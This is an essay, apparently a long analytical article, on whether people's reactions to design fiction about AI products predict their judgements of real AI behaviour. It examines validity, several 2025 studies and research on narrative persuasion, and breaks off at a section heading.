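# Do reactions to design fiction predict how people judge real AI behaviour?

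## What design fiction is and what a valid answer would be

Design fiction is a method that presents an imagined technology in a story or an object so that people can react to it. The object may be a short film, a magazine advert, a catalogue page or the manual for a machine nobody has built. The method began among designers and artists. Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have since adopted it to ask about products that do not exist yet, including AI products. For *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), researchers invented an AI agent named Idy, put situations involving it on story cards, and asked designers and design researchers in the UK individually for their reactions.

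Design fiction appeals to developers because they have to decide how an AI system will behave before anyone has lived with it, and a story costs far less than a working system. But reactions to the story help them only if people who approve of an imagined behaviour also approve of it when a real system does it to them. Testing that link requires a clear account of what design fiction is and what it would mean for a reaction to be right.

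### The prototype inside the story

The most quoted definition of design fiction comes from the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who called it "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change" in Slate's *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012). Film scholars use "diegetic" for whatever belongs to the world of the story. Lindley's *A Thesis About Design Fiction* (2018) gives the example of the beach landing in *Saving Private Ryan*, where the gunfire and engines are diegetic because the soldiers can hear them, but the orchestra on the soundtrack is not. A diegetic prototype is a fictional product that works within its story. The characters rely on it, and it has none of the faults of an unfinished laboratory device.

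The term "diegetic prototype" comes from David Kirby, who studies how film-makers and scientists work together. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) uses it to explain how popular films help to bring about real technologies. His definition, reproduced in *Lab Coats In Hollywood* by the design group Near Future Laboratory, covers film scenes that demonstrate "a technology's need, viability and benevolence" to large audiences. Lindley gives Kirby's example of the artificial heart in the film *Threshold*. A device that looks necessary, normal and workable on screen may come to look that way to audiences outside the cinema too. The central concept of design fiction therefore began as an account of persuasion, and anyone who uses a diegetic prototype to find out what people want is using something Kirby singled out because it can change what people think.

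*Back to the Future* (Lindley and Coulton, 2015) breaks Sterling's definition into three parts, none of which is measurement: a design fiction creates a story world, prototypes something within it, and does so to open a space for discussion.

*Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design* (Blythe and Encinas, 2018) traces the phrase "design fiction" to a 2003 paper by Alex Milton, who applied it to objects that the designer Noam Toran had made for men missing a former partner. One object slowly winds the sheet off the sleeper, and another plays the sound of breathing beside the pillow. Sterling used the phrase in his 2005 book *Shaping Things* for writing that resembles science fiction but stays closer to the plausible, and Lindley thinks this was a separate origin. In 2009, Julian Bleecker of Near Future Laboratory turned the phrase into a practice with a long essay. He summarises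 design fiction in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009) as "making things that tell stories".

Toran had trained at the Royal College of Art in London while Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby were teaching "critical design" there, an approach in which objects are meant to provoke argument and need not solve a problem. Companies later adopted the form. Microsoft made promotional films of this sort, and Google released videos of imagined uses of its Glass headset. Blythe and Encinas write that design fiction "begins as critique but ends as technique". Neither critical designers nor companies had much reason to check whether viewers' first reactions would stay the same once they encountered the real product.

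### Vignettes, usability tests and forecasts

A design fiction might be about an imaginary home assistant that keeps track of its user's medicine and may tell a relative when the user skips a dose. The fiction could be a three-minute film in which a daughter reads the alert during a meeting and has to decide whether to ring her father. It could also be the leaflet that the manufacturer posts to family members, with a cheerful photograph and small print.

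A survey researcher would more likely write a vignette, a short description of a situation, often varied at random between respondents, followed by a question. Some respondents read that a man of 74 has skipped his blood-pressure tablet and that the assistant has told his daughter. Others read the same lines with a vitamin pill in place of the tablet. They all rate how acceptable they find the assistant's behaviour, and because only the pill differs, the researcher can attribute an average difference in their ratings to it. The film doesn't allow this inference because its casting, its music and the father's temper all reach the viewer together. But it does provide context, since, as Lindley and Coulton point out, a design fiction demonstrates the concept and its surroundings at the same time.

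Usability testers would give people a working alert screen and time how long they take to find the switch that turns the alerts off. Blythe and Encinas list the traditional measures for such prototypes as time on task, ease of use and ease of learning. Imagination Lancaster, a design research group at Lancaster University, says design fiction is concerned with how technologies will affect people's lives, not how people might interact with them. Alerts that are easy to switch off may still damage the father's relationship with his daughter.

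Finally, a forecast states how likely something is, and designers in this tradition mostly decline to make one. In *A systematic literature review of the speculative design process*, Cardenas Cordova, Kelly and Rezayan (2025) reviewed 52 studies from speculative design, the wider field in which many writers place design fiction. They stress that the approach does not aim to predict the future. It deals mainly in plausible futures, which need not be the most probable ones. A film about the home assistant could be worth making even if no firm ever sells one.

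Cardenas Cordova and colleagues note that researchers use "design fiction", "critical design" and "speculative design" in overlapping ways, sometimes within one study, so a reader has to look at what participants saw. Sterling does draw a firm line between design fiction and hoaxes in the Slate interview, saying that the designer must not try to convince anyone that the product exists. Participants therefore know that nothing depends on their answers, which may differ from the choices they would make if the consequences were real. This difference is called hypothetical bias.

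Some design fiction includes invented evidence as well as an invented product. Blythe and Encinas reproduce the abstract of a study that never took place, about a system called "Unworldly Goods" that picks one of its user's possessions each week, auctions it on eBay and gives the money to charity. Eight of the ten participants drop out, six of them as soon as something expensive sells. The drop-out rate may be a shrewd guess about human nature, but it is still a guess. Only real readers' reactions to the abstract could count as data about users.

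### Preferences about what an AI system does

A preference about AI behaviour is a view of what the system should do in a given situation. Many of these preferences concern when it should refuse a request, disclose something, act without being asked, remember what it has learned, or defer to a person who wants something else. The home assistant faces all of these choices within a week. The father asks it to record that he has taken a tablet when he has not. His daughter asks how often he forgets. He tells it to keep quiet about Tuesday, and it has to decide whether to keep Tuesday in the record and whether his instruction overrides the arrangement his daughter made when she set up the device.

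A study can also easily collect other opinions by accident, such as whether participants enjoyed the film, want to buy the device, or expect every home to have one in ten years. None of these opinions settles what the assistant should do in a particular situation.

The task in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that act without waiting for a request, comes closer. Participants saw a storyboard of an activity, chose the more appropriate of two responses by the assistant and briefly explained why. Because both responses were to the same situation, participants were comparing behaviours. The Idy cards asked for a reaction to the situation, which could be a worry, a joke or a question. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum would count all of these as useful. In *Evaluating Design Fiction* (2020), they write that design fiction used to study people is valuable to the extent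 that it reveals participants' concerns, values, biases, fears, hopes and confusions. That standard is sensible, but knowing what someone fears doesn't establish which of two behaviours they would prefer. A woman who dreads surveillance in old age might still want her daughter to know about a missed heart tablet. The researcher has to ask her or infer her preference, and the inference may be wrong.

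### What would make an answer valid

Construct validity is the degree to which an answer measures what the researcher thinks it measures. Suppose viewers of the film condemn the assistant for alerting the daughter. They may object to the alert, or they may dislike the daughter because the actress played her as a bully. In the second case, the researcher has mistaken a response to the performance for a judgement of the AI's behaviour.

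Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts a later outcome. Here the outcome is judgement in use, meaning how people rate, choose or keep using an AI system once they have experience with it. Using a system can change what people want, so this benchmark is open to dispute. If viewers who approve of the alert in the film are more likely than other viewers to leave it switched on at home, the film has some predictive validity for that behaviour.

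Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions resemble ordinary life and how far its findings apply there. Viewing a design fiction once in a quiet room, while a researcher waits for an opinion, has little in common with getting reminders at breakfast for months.

Realism does not guarantee that reactions to a design fiction will predict later behaviour. A film could reproduce the father's kitchen in every detail and still draw reactions that predict nothing, while a plain one-line question might predict fairly well. Finding out requires comparing people's answers with what they later do.

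Baumer and colleagues raise a serious objection to asking for predictive validity at all. They argue that reviewers often hold design fiction to a standard that does not fit the knowledge it seeks, and that a fiction which puts its story first does not set out to show generalisable claims or predictive power. That seems right for a piece meant to unsettle its audience, but it does not cover a researcher who shows the piece to thirty people and concludes that users want the assistant to ask before it tells anyone. Although speculative designers do not claim to predict which technologies will arrive, the researcher is making a claim about how people would judge one if it did, and that claim can be false.

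### Level, order, drivers and range

How false a study's conclusion is, and in what way, depends on whether the conclusion is about level or order. Level is how many people accept a behaviour, and order is how people rank the behaviours by preference. Suppose the designers of the home assistant are choosing among four ways of handling a missed dose, and test all four first with a design fiction and later in people's homes. All the figures in the table are invented, and the last two columns show two different ways the home trial might turn out.

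| What the assistant does after a missed dose | Approval when imagined | Approval in use, if answers shrink | Approval in use, if answers reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user every time before telling the relative | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Gives the user an hour to object, then tells the relative | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Tells the relative at once and notifies the user | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Sends the relative a weekly summary without interrupting the user | 20% | 15% | 80% |

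If the answers shrink, approval of each behaviour in use is three quarters of its imagined approval. The average falls from 50% to 37.5%, but the ranking stays the same, so designers who only wanted the best-liked behaviour would have picked it correctly. Designers who release anything a majority accepts would have wrongly released the one-hour delay, which 60% approved of in the study but only 45% approve of in the home. They could correct for the shrinkage if they knew its size from earlier products, but they couldn't work it out from the imagined answers alone.

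If the answers reverse, the average is 50% both times. A researcher who compared only the averages would report perfect agreement, and designers who trusted the study would release the behaviour that people like least. The individual predictions are off by 60, 20, 20 and 60 points, but these errors cancel in the average because two are too high and two are too low. Such a reversal might happen because being asked for permission sounds respectful in a story but may become very annoying by the third week of living with it.

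Saying that imagined reactions "matched" later behaviour therefore means little unless we know whether the level or the order matched. A firm deciding whether to build the product needs to know the level, but one that has already decided to build it and is choosing the default setting can use a poor estimate of the level as long as the order is right.

Drivers are the features that change people's answers, such as how dangerous the missed dose is or whether the user agreed to the arrangement beforehand. For the third behaviour in the table, telling the relative at once, suppose that half the participants read about a user who had agreed in advance. Imagined approval is 50% in that half and 30% in the other, while the corresponding figures in real use are 40% and 20%. The study then gets the level of approval ten points too high in both groups, but it gets the effect of prior agreement, 20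 points, exactly right. Vignette studies are designed to find such effects. A single film shows only one combination of features, and although viewers can say what swayed them, their explanations can't replace a comparison. Researchers could make that comparison with two cuts of the film that are identical except for a scene in which the father signs the form.

The range of concerns is a list of what people can think to raise, without percentages. Baumer and colleagues describe a study in which Ambe and colleagues asked older amateur writers for short stories about sensing and tracking technologies, then analysed the stories for the writers' worries and hopes. One writer might point out that a daughter will stop ringing her father once a machine reports on him, and one person is enough to put that concern on the list. The list will include some concerns that never come up in use and miss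 others that do.

Small groups are much better at revealing concerns than at estimating levels of approval. If a share *p* of the population holds a concern, and everyone who holds it would voice it, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants raises it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten participants, the chance is 89% for a concern that one person in five holds, and 40% for a concern that one in twenty holds. But if six of those ten participants approve of the alert, the 95% confidence interval for approval in the population runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to guide a design decision.

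## How a design fiction study turns a story into claims about users

Three AI studies from 2025 drew their conclusions from small groups. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, interviewed 16 teenagers in the United States about four invented medical tools. *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* presented an invented agent, Idy, to ten designers and design researchers. Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and News Consumption*, presented six fictions about AI news services to eight experts. No participant used a working version of the products, yet all three papers end with advice for the people who would build them. To reach that advice, each team chose a technology, wrote a fiction, collected reactions and sorted them into themes, and each step added some information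 and lost some.

### Choosing the technology and writing the fiction

Lee and colleagues searched the literature on health AI, consulted the two doctors on their team, and chose two tools for the clinic and two for personal use. The doctors helped keep the fictions close to real medical practice. But adults had chosen the tools that the teenagers responded to, so a tool that a 15-year-old would have asked for could come up only if someone happened to mention it.

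The researchers presented each tool on slides, with a stock image and a few sentences of text. They first showed a version close to existing products, then a more advanced one.

| Tool | Version close to existing products | Future version | Typical reaction to the future version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScribeBot | Transcribes and summarises a doctor's appointment | Also films the patient's face and body and analyses the recording | Unease about the filming, though a few saw benefits |
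| HealthRisk AI | Calculates a patient's risk of illness from a large set of records | Prescribes medicines without a doctor's approval | A doctor should check |
| Wellbeing AI | Tracks daily habits and gives health advice | Reads emotions from the face and alerts a doctor to serious problems | Enthusiasm for the alert, discomfort with the emotion tracking |
| MedHealthGPT | Suggests causes of symptoms and offers emotional support | Diagnoses mental illness and acts as a therapist | Helpful, but no replacement for a person |

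The choice of versions determines what participants can compare. HealthRisk AI goes from giving a doctor a risk score to prescribing with no doctor. There are many possible arrangements in between, such as letting the tool renew repeat prescriptions but pass anything new to a doctor, or having a pharmacist approve its choices. The future version offered none of these, so when the teenagers asked for a doctor, they were choosing a doctor over nobody. Their request shows little about how much human checking they would want in a system that already had some.

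Fictions also describe their tools with facts that are not yet true of any real product. Participants trusted HealthRisk AI's scores partly because the fiction said the tool had drawn on 30,000 patient charts. The number of charts doesn't measure accuracy, though, and when the teenagers thought about accuracy they drew on what they already knew. They mentioned ChatGPT's mistakes, watches that miscount steps, and Google searches that had made a headache seem like something frightening. Their opinions of the imagined tools therefore partly reflected the real tools they had used by the summer of 2024.

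When a fiction combines several behaviours, people's overall opinion of it can hide the fact that they like some and dislike others. The interviewers asked separately about Wellbeing AI's alerts to doctors and its emotion tracking, and participants welcomed one and disliked the other. A single rating of the whole tool would have blended these reactions into mild approval or disapproval, which would not have helped a designer.

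Kiskola and colleagues held two workshops in which researchers from several fields came up with 20 concepts for AI news services. The first author added 23 more and turned the collection into 12 fictions, which the team cut to six. In *Zenith*, a woman who avoids the news hears from a cheerful assistant that a war is escalating and then, without a pause, that her shares have risen. *NewsLens* is an app that rewrites articles to suit the reader's political and religious views. In *Together*, a television's artificial newsreader changes depending on who is in the room.

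The team gave priority to ideas that had come up repeatedly and wanted the fictions to be somewhat provocative. Provocative fictions are good for starting an argument. But estimating how many readers would accept a rewritten article requires a typical version of the feature, and selecting for provocation makes a typical version less likely.

The Idy fiction follows a software firm that is designing a hiking app. Sandra cannot find a picture she once saved, and Dave keeps returning to the same idea. Many of the cards include a question about how Idy could help, which presupposes that Idy should do something. A designer who would rather search her own folders has to reject that premise to say so.

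### Collecting the reactions

In an interview, the researcher can follow up on unexpected answers. Lee and colleagues interviewed each teenager by video for about an hour, asking for first thoughts, advantages, concerns and situations in which the tool might help. One participant worried that ScribeBot would write down a conversation about mental health and that the doctor would then tell the teenager's parents. Adults writing a survey might well have missed that concern, because most adults no longer have a parent whom their doctor might tell.

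The same questions limit what the answers can establish, because most people asked for advantages and then for concerns will come up with some of each. Lee and colleagues report that adolescents view health AI with "cautious optimism", but those questions would produce a similar result for almost any product. The answers also don't show which advantages or concerns would decide whether a teenager used the tool.

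The Idy researchers replaced the interview guide with a deck of 21 cards. Some cards only told the story, some added a question, and others had a solution from the researchers under a flap. Participants gave their own answer before they lifted the flap and criticised the researchers' solution. This order kept the solution on that card from influencing their answer, although by the later cards they had already seen many of the researchers' ideas. Sessions lasted 54 minutes on average, including a worksheet at the end, which left less than three minutes for each card.

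The researchers made one of their solutions deliberately excessive. In it, Idy locks a tired designer out of the platform for a day so that he takes a break. Participants' explanations of what they dislike about this may be useful. But rejecting a lockout doesn't show whether someone would accept a reminder to take a break, which a vendor is much more likely to build.

Workshops let participants correct and extend each other's arguments. Kiskola and colleagues asked the four experts from outside their design team to spend two to three hours on written questions. They then held two four-hour workshops for all eight experts, with four or five people in each. Participants discussed why the imagined services might be inadequate and what would make them acceptable. One expert pointed out that if a power plant had an accident, people would need to know to close their windows, so *Zenith* would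 have to recognise this as news it could not soften or leave out. The objection is precise and useful, and it holds whether or not the other seven experts share it.

Participants in a workshop don't form their judgments independently. Most of the experts knew each other, and four of the eight belonged to the team that had made the fictions. They agreed that humour and creativity in children's news often come at the expense of accuracy. They may be right, but because they reached this view together over hours of discussion, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be.

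In story completion, participants do more of the writing, continuing a story from an opening the researcher supplies. For the home assistant that monitors medicines, the opening might describe a man who has told the assistant not to mention the tablet he missed on Tuesday, and whose daughter asks it on Wednesday how he has been. Participants decide how the assistant answers, and they bring in assumptions that an interviewer might never think to ask about.

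Participants also make choices for the sake of the plot. One may have the assistant betray the father because a betrayal makes a livelier ending. Unless the researcher asks afterwards, nobody can tell whether the writer expects this behaviour, approves of it or just enjoyed writing it. Baumer and colleagues note that participants' stories need not be good literature, since the researcher reads them for what they reveal about the people who wrote them. That is fair, but it makes the follow-up question more important, because designers care about what the writer expects or approves of, and the story alone leaves that unclear.

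### Sorting the reactions into themes

Researchers usually analyse the transcripts by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages and grouping the codes into themes. Lee and colleagues' codes included "human involvement" and "family health history". The Idy researchers started with 12 tentative themes, reduced them to eight, and grouped those under three headings: the roles an agent could play, the division of authority between designers and AI, and ways to communicate with an agent without typing prompts.

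Themes show what people talked about and often why, but mostly not how many people held a view or how strongly. Lee and colleagues write that "most" participants felt one thing and "a few" another, which is reasonable with 16 people, but readers can't tell from this how high approval was.

The list of concerns may also be incomplete. Lee and colleagues describe reaching saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new insights. But interviews can stop producing new insights while less common concerns are still missing. Even among 16 randomly chosen teenagers, a concern that one in twenty holds would go unmentioned about 44% of the time. With a medical tool, a less common concern may be a serious one.

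Coding also requires interpretation, which can change the meaning of a participant's idea. Aaron, a participant in the Idy study, suggested that an agent might deliberately misplace some of a designer's material, because the unexpected combinations could give her ideas. The researchers took this as an opportunity for agents to give wrong information on purpose, so that designers stay alert and rely less on AI. They printed Aaron's words, so a reader can see that he was talking about inspiration rather than vigilance, but someone who read only their conclusion would credit him with a preference he never expressed.

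Kiskola and colleagues were more open about what they chose to keep. After a first round of analysis, they decided to concentrate on critical thoughts about the fictions' assumptions and risks. They describe benefits, such as reaching people who avoid the news, more briefly, and report that the risks appeared to far outweigh them. Readers cannot check that balance, because the workshop questions and the analysis both favoured criticism.

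### Where a reaction becomes a claim

The health study moves from story to claims about users in its introduction, where Lee and colleagues write that adolescents "preferred human involvement when utilizing health AI". This is well supported as a summary of what the 16 participants said. One participant said they might trust an AI prescription if health professionals did, but would still want a real person to look it over. That answer is stronger evidence of the preference than a plain refusal would be, because the participant wanted a person involved even if they trusted the AI.

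However, the sentence is about adolescents, and Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from two summer programmes for school students interested in healthcare careers. These students may value doctors and nurses more than their classmates do. This is a bigger problem than the small sample. If 16 randomly chosen teenagers had all wanted a doctor involved, the 95% confidence interval for teenagers in general would run from about 79% to 100%.

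Lee and colleagues then move from preference to advice, writing that future tools "should be designed to allow adolescent users to interact with the outputs". Participants had said that a risk score could help them take precautions, and some feared becoming dependent on a tracker's recommendations. Explanations that users can explore are a sensible response. But the study did not ask anyone to choose between such explanations and a plain score, and teenagers who like the thought of learning about their health may not open the explanations in everyday use. The researchers list limitations only about where participants came from and their age, sex, health and ethnicity. They do not mention that the same teenagers might judge a working tool differently.

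The Idy researchers write that "participants want designers to maintain authority and agency over creative decision-making". Immediately afterwards, under "Design directions", they tell developers to "position AI agents as semi-autonomous assistants" and leave core creative decisions to the designer. This design direction gives the same advice for all creative work, although Julia, another participant, said she would welcome unprompted suggestions while playing with ideas but not while carrying out a plan under pressure. The findings include her point, and the researchers later propose a framework in which an agent's role varies with the task.

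They also acknowledge that they have not tested the solutions they suggest and that later studies must do so. That caution is proper, but it does not cover their claim about what designers want, which they present as a finding.

Kiskola and colleagues arrive at their advice differently. One expert argued that if viewers of *Together* could choose a newsreader's appearance, minorities might see themselves represented more often, but overall diversity might fall if the majority also chose presenters who looked like them. In the paper's discussion, Kiskola and colleagues turn this argument into the advice that "Designers should consider how customization features" may reinforce existing biases. They then propose making default settings inclusive and suggesting presenters from other backgrounds.

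This advice rests on an argument about consequences, not on a claim about what users prefer. But the argument assumes that many viewers would pick a presenter who resembles them, and no ordinary viewers took part in the workshops. The same limitation applies to the experts' doubts that people would let such services into their homes, or that readers want the truth as much as the fictions imply. Kiskola and colleagues cite surveys and earlier research on some of these points, which provide stronger evidence on them than the workshops do.

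### What reviews of the field found

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers, published between 2015 and early 2025, in which researchers used scenarios to explore a technology's future. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The search terms included "speculative design" and "speculative fiction" but not "design fiction", so the review covers the surrounding field better than it covers design fiction itself.

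The most common purpose, in 22 of the 59 papers, was to learn the needs and values of the people a technology would affect. Another 12 aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures, ten to provoke ethical reflection, ten to anticipate threats, and five to explore how people perceive new technologies. Making claims about what people want is therefore a main use of the method, not an occasional lapse in studies meant to provoke debate.

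Barnett and colleagues also graded how much influence participants had. In 21 papers, the largest group, researchers only consulted people, for example by asking them to rank options or give feedback. Experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those 21. In 17 papers participants helped to create the scenarios, in 13 they could alter what the researchers had made, and in only five did they have real authority over the process and its outcome. Three papers had no participants at all. Giving participants more influence brings in futures that researchers would not have thought of, which widens the range of what a study can find. It does not by itself make the answers better forecasts, because people can misjudge how they will later react to a product they invented.

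For each paper, the reviewers recorded details such as the technology, who wrote the scenarios, who judged them, the medium, the purpose and the level of participation. They list no variable for whether anyone later compared the judgements with the use of a real system. Some studies may have made this comparison, but its absence from the list suggests that researchers in this field don't regard it as a normal part of the method.

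In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a much larger sample of 2,621 influential HCI papers from 2008 to 2023. Of these, 205 developed a picture of the future in some depth, and 259 mentioned the future only in passing. They conclude that technology still drives most thinking about the future in HCI, although a growing number of researchers question technology-driven visions.

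In their account of earlier work, they complain that researchers seldom examine whether far-future scenarios are plausible and often leap to a distant future without describing how the world got there. Both complaints matter for preferences. The teenager who might trust an AI prescription if doctors did shows why the missing steps are important. A patient whose doctor has used such a tool for ten years is in a different position from one who encounters it for the first time, and a slide that describes only the tool leaves participants to guess which situation applies to them.

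Sanchez and colleagues also sort papers by stance. A normative paper promotes a particular future, an explorative one considers several without recommending any, and a predictive one presents a future as likely. Lee and colleagues call their study exploratory and then tell designers what future tools should do. By these definitions, the study begins as explorative and ends as normative, although it relies on the same interviews throughout.

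### When prediction is not the aim

Baumer and colleagues offer the main defence of design fiction against such criticism. They invented a conference paper that combines fieldwork with design fictions, then wrote five conflicting reviews of it. One reviewer calls the fictions preposterous or half-baked and recommends rejection. Another wants more critical theory, and a third wants prototypes. The two who recommend acceptance value what the paper shows about its participants. Each reviewer applies the standards of a different tradition, of which Baumer and colleagues distinguish six: critical design, literary theory, studio criticism, user studies, scenarios and personas, and thought experiments. In their view, reviewers should first ask what kind of knowledge a piece of work is meant to produce, then judge it by a standard that fits.

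The argument is persuasive for work meant to unsettle an audience, and even a fiction that researchers show to participants can be useful if it is a poor forecast. Baumer and colleagues mention deliberately "broken" designs, whose faults provoke people into describing a future they would prefer. The card on which Idy locks a designer out works this way, and a reviewer who insisted on realism would reject it.

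This defence covers most of what Kiskola and colleagues did. They set out to examine how AI news services might affect society, and experts produced arguments that readers can weigh. The objection about the power plant, if sound, would be sound however much the public liked *Zenith*.

It doesn't cover claims about what users prefer, and Baumer and colleagues do not say it does. They judge research with participants by what it reveals about those people. The invented reviewer who represents this tradition wants to know exactly what the researchers told participants and asks for member checking, in which researchers take their interpretations back to the people they studied.

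Member checking would have been valuable in the Idy study. Aaron could have explained that he wanted misplaced images for inspiration and did not want to be kept on his guard. But he could not have said whether he would still like the feature after a month of hunting for a client's logo. So even a study that fully meets this standard supports claims only about what participants think and fear now, and further evidence is needed to connect those reactions to what users will want from a working system.

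A defender could reply that nobody claimed more, because "preferred" describes what participants said and "should" is the customary way to end an HCI paper, which experienced readers treat as a suggestion. This defence has some merit. In Baumer and colleagues' invented reviews, which exaggerate features of real ones, the most enthusiastic reviewer complains only that the paper doesn't say enough about what designers should do. Researchers who expect such reviews have a reason to write recommendations they aren't firmly committed to.

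But a developer deciding whether an AI system may act without approval might not know the custom, and would then read "adolescents preferred human involvement" as evidence about customers. It may still be right to have a doctor check every prescription. The best reasons are that the wrong medicine can cause harm and that someone needs to be accountable, and these would hold even if all 16 teenagers had been happy to do without the doctor.

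Baumer and colleagues' own test, "what knowledge is being claimed here?", therefore leads to a stricter standard for such recommendations, which researchers can meet by claiming less. Lee and colleagues' interviews show that a teenager may keep quiet in front of an AI scribe for fear that a parent will find out. A clinic could act on that by giving some patients a clear promise of confidentiality and a switch that turns the scribe off, then checking whether they tell the doctor more.

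## How the story shapes the reaction

When a teenager worries that an AI scribe might tell a parent a secret, the worry probably comes from the teenager's own life. Other reactions are less useful because people repeat disasters from films, adopt the storyteller's opinion, agree with the people beside them, or answer in generalities when the product seems remote. The researcher may then record a preference that the study helped to create.

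### Filling the gaps from films

No story describes its world completely, so the audience has to supply the rest. The literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan proposed that people imagine a fictional world as close as possible to the one they know, and *I Beg to Differ* (Cheon, Sher and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to design fiction. This works well for familiar things such as kitchens and telephones. But until recently few people had dealt with a machine that made decisions for them, and much of what they knew about such machines came from films.

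Cheon and colleagues asked 25 students to write about themselves and a shared neighbourhood robot. The prompt gave a time, a place and a reason for the robot, but one student, Nathan, set his story in the year 252525, after several robot uprisings, and cast himself as a private investigator who hunts rogue machines. The story reveals little about what he would want from a shared robot.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied this borrowing by interviewing 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. None of the students was taking a science or engineering degree. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a negative and a positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

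Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

The students' negative futures had plots involving uprisings, machine dictators and people who no longer had anything useful to do. About a third of the students sometimes named a film and relied on the interviewer to understand. Most of the positive futures were brief and close to the present, with robots that washed the dishes, houses that responded to spoken commands, and better healthcare. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories about good futures. Most students thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years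 away. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films too gloomy.

A design fiction study that produces many fears and few hopes may reflect the plots participants can draw on rather than what they expect. A participant can describe in detail how a home assistant destroys a family without expecting this to happen or wanting the assistant banned. To tell the difference, researchers can ask about expectations separately, as Vicsek and Pinter did. People may also dismiss a real risk because it sounds like a film.

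A sample of sixty students in one city cannot show how common this borrowing is among older people or in other countries, and asking for a "very negative future" with robots makes a mention of *Terminator* more likely. The habit may also be fading. Many students in the second round had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they relied more on that experience and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

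People can also borrow a plot from a film without taking their opinions from it. In Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a survey experiment in which they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition, and asked half the respondents about science-fiction films first. Neither change had a significant effect overall. Only the keenest viewers of such films were more opposed to the weapons, especially after answering the film questions. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

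The Budapest students mentioned it constantly, probably in part because the interviewers had asked them to imagine a world, while the Americans were judging a weapon. Design fiction asks people both to imagine and to judge. If films mainly affect what people imagine, they will distort which concerns people raise more than how much people approve.

### How a story persuades

A design fiction can also change people's minds while they watch it. Psychologists explain much of this through narrative transportation, a state of absorption in which attention, mental images and feelings all centre on the story's events. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, argue that absorbed readers lose touch with facts that contradict the story, care more about its characters, and are less likely to dispute what they read. Green and Appel (2024) still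 list lower resistance to persuasion as a possible result.

Green and Brock gave students a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students then rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about related beliefs. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed readers scored 96 out of 120 on support for restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, and the less absorbed readers scored 87. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant when Green and Brock pooled three experiments, which had 440 students in total. The more absorbed readers also thought stabbings were more frequent than the less absorbed readers did.

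To test whether people who already feared psychiatric patients found the story more gripping, Green and Brock studied another 50 students whose beliefs they had measured weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, with 258 participants and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story's implied beliefs fell as well. This is better evidence that absorption helps to change readers' beliefs.

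In the first experiment, Green and Brock also told some students that the story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were, and little to what they believed. About a third could not recall the label, but the result was much the same among those who could. The one exception was that students told the story was fiction thought violence was more likely than those told it came from a newspaper. Bruce Sterling's rule that design fiction must not be a hoax therefore prevents deception, but it doesn't stop the fiction from persuading people. Viewers who know that the home assistant is imaginary may still accept the film's portrayal of it.

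Plausible detail may add to the effect. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 undergraduates read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that details such as a convincing kitchen or a carefully written leaflet might make a design fiction more persuasive as well as easier to understand.

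People who help write the story may change their views too. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write about how an event would affect their own lives. The first experiment, with 1,007 people, used a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. The second, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites. Participants either used the system to write a personal story about the event, read an expert-written vignette on the same general topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations.

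| Topic | Comparison group | Increase in how close the risk felt | Increase in policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read a vignette | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Read a vignette | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Both topics came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for satellite security rose far more than support for science funding. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic. That is a problem for design fiction, which usually deals with products unfamiliar to everyone. If a researcher asks people to write themselves into a story about the home assistant and then asks what they want from it, the writing may already have changed their answer.

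The comparison with the vignettes is imperfect because the events also differed. The science-funding vignette was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, while the writers imagined a long wait for treatment. Some of the difference may come from the events rather than from putting the reader into the story.

A moving story does not always change opinions. In the climate experiment *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), stories from 2050 increased readers' empathy with people living then, but did not detectably change their support for climate policy or their charitable giving. Many people have held a view on climate policy for years, which may make it harder to change than a view on satellite security. Opinions about an invented assistant are probably more like those about satellite security.

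### Pleasing the author and each other

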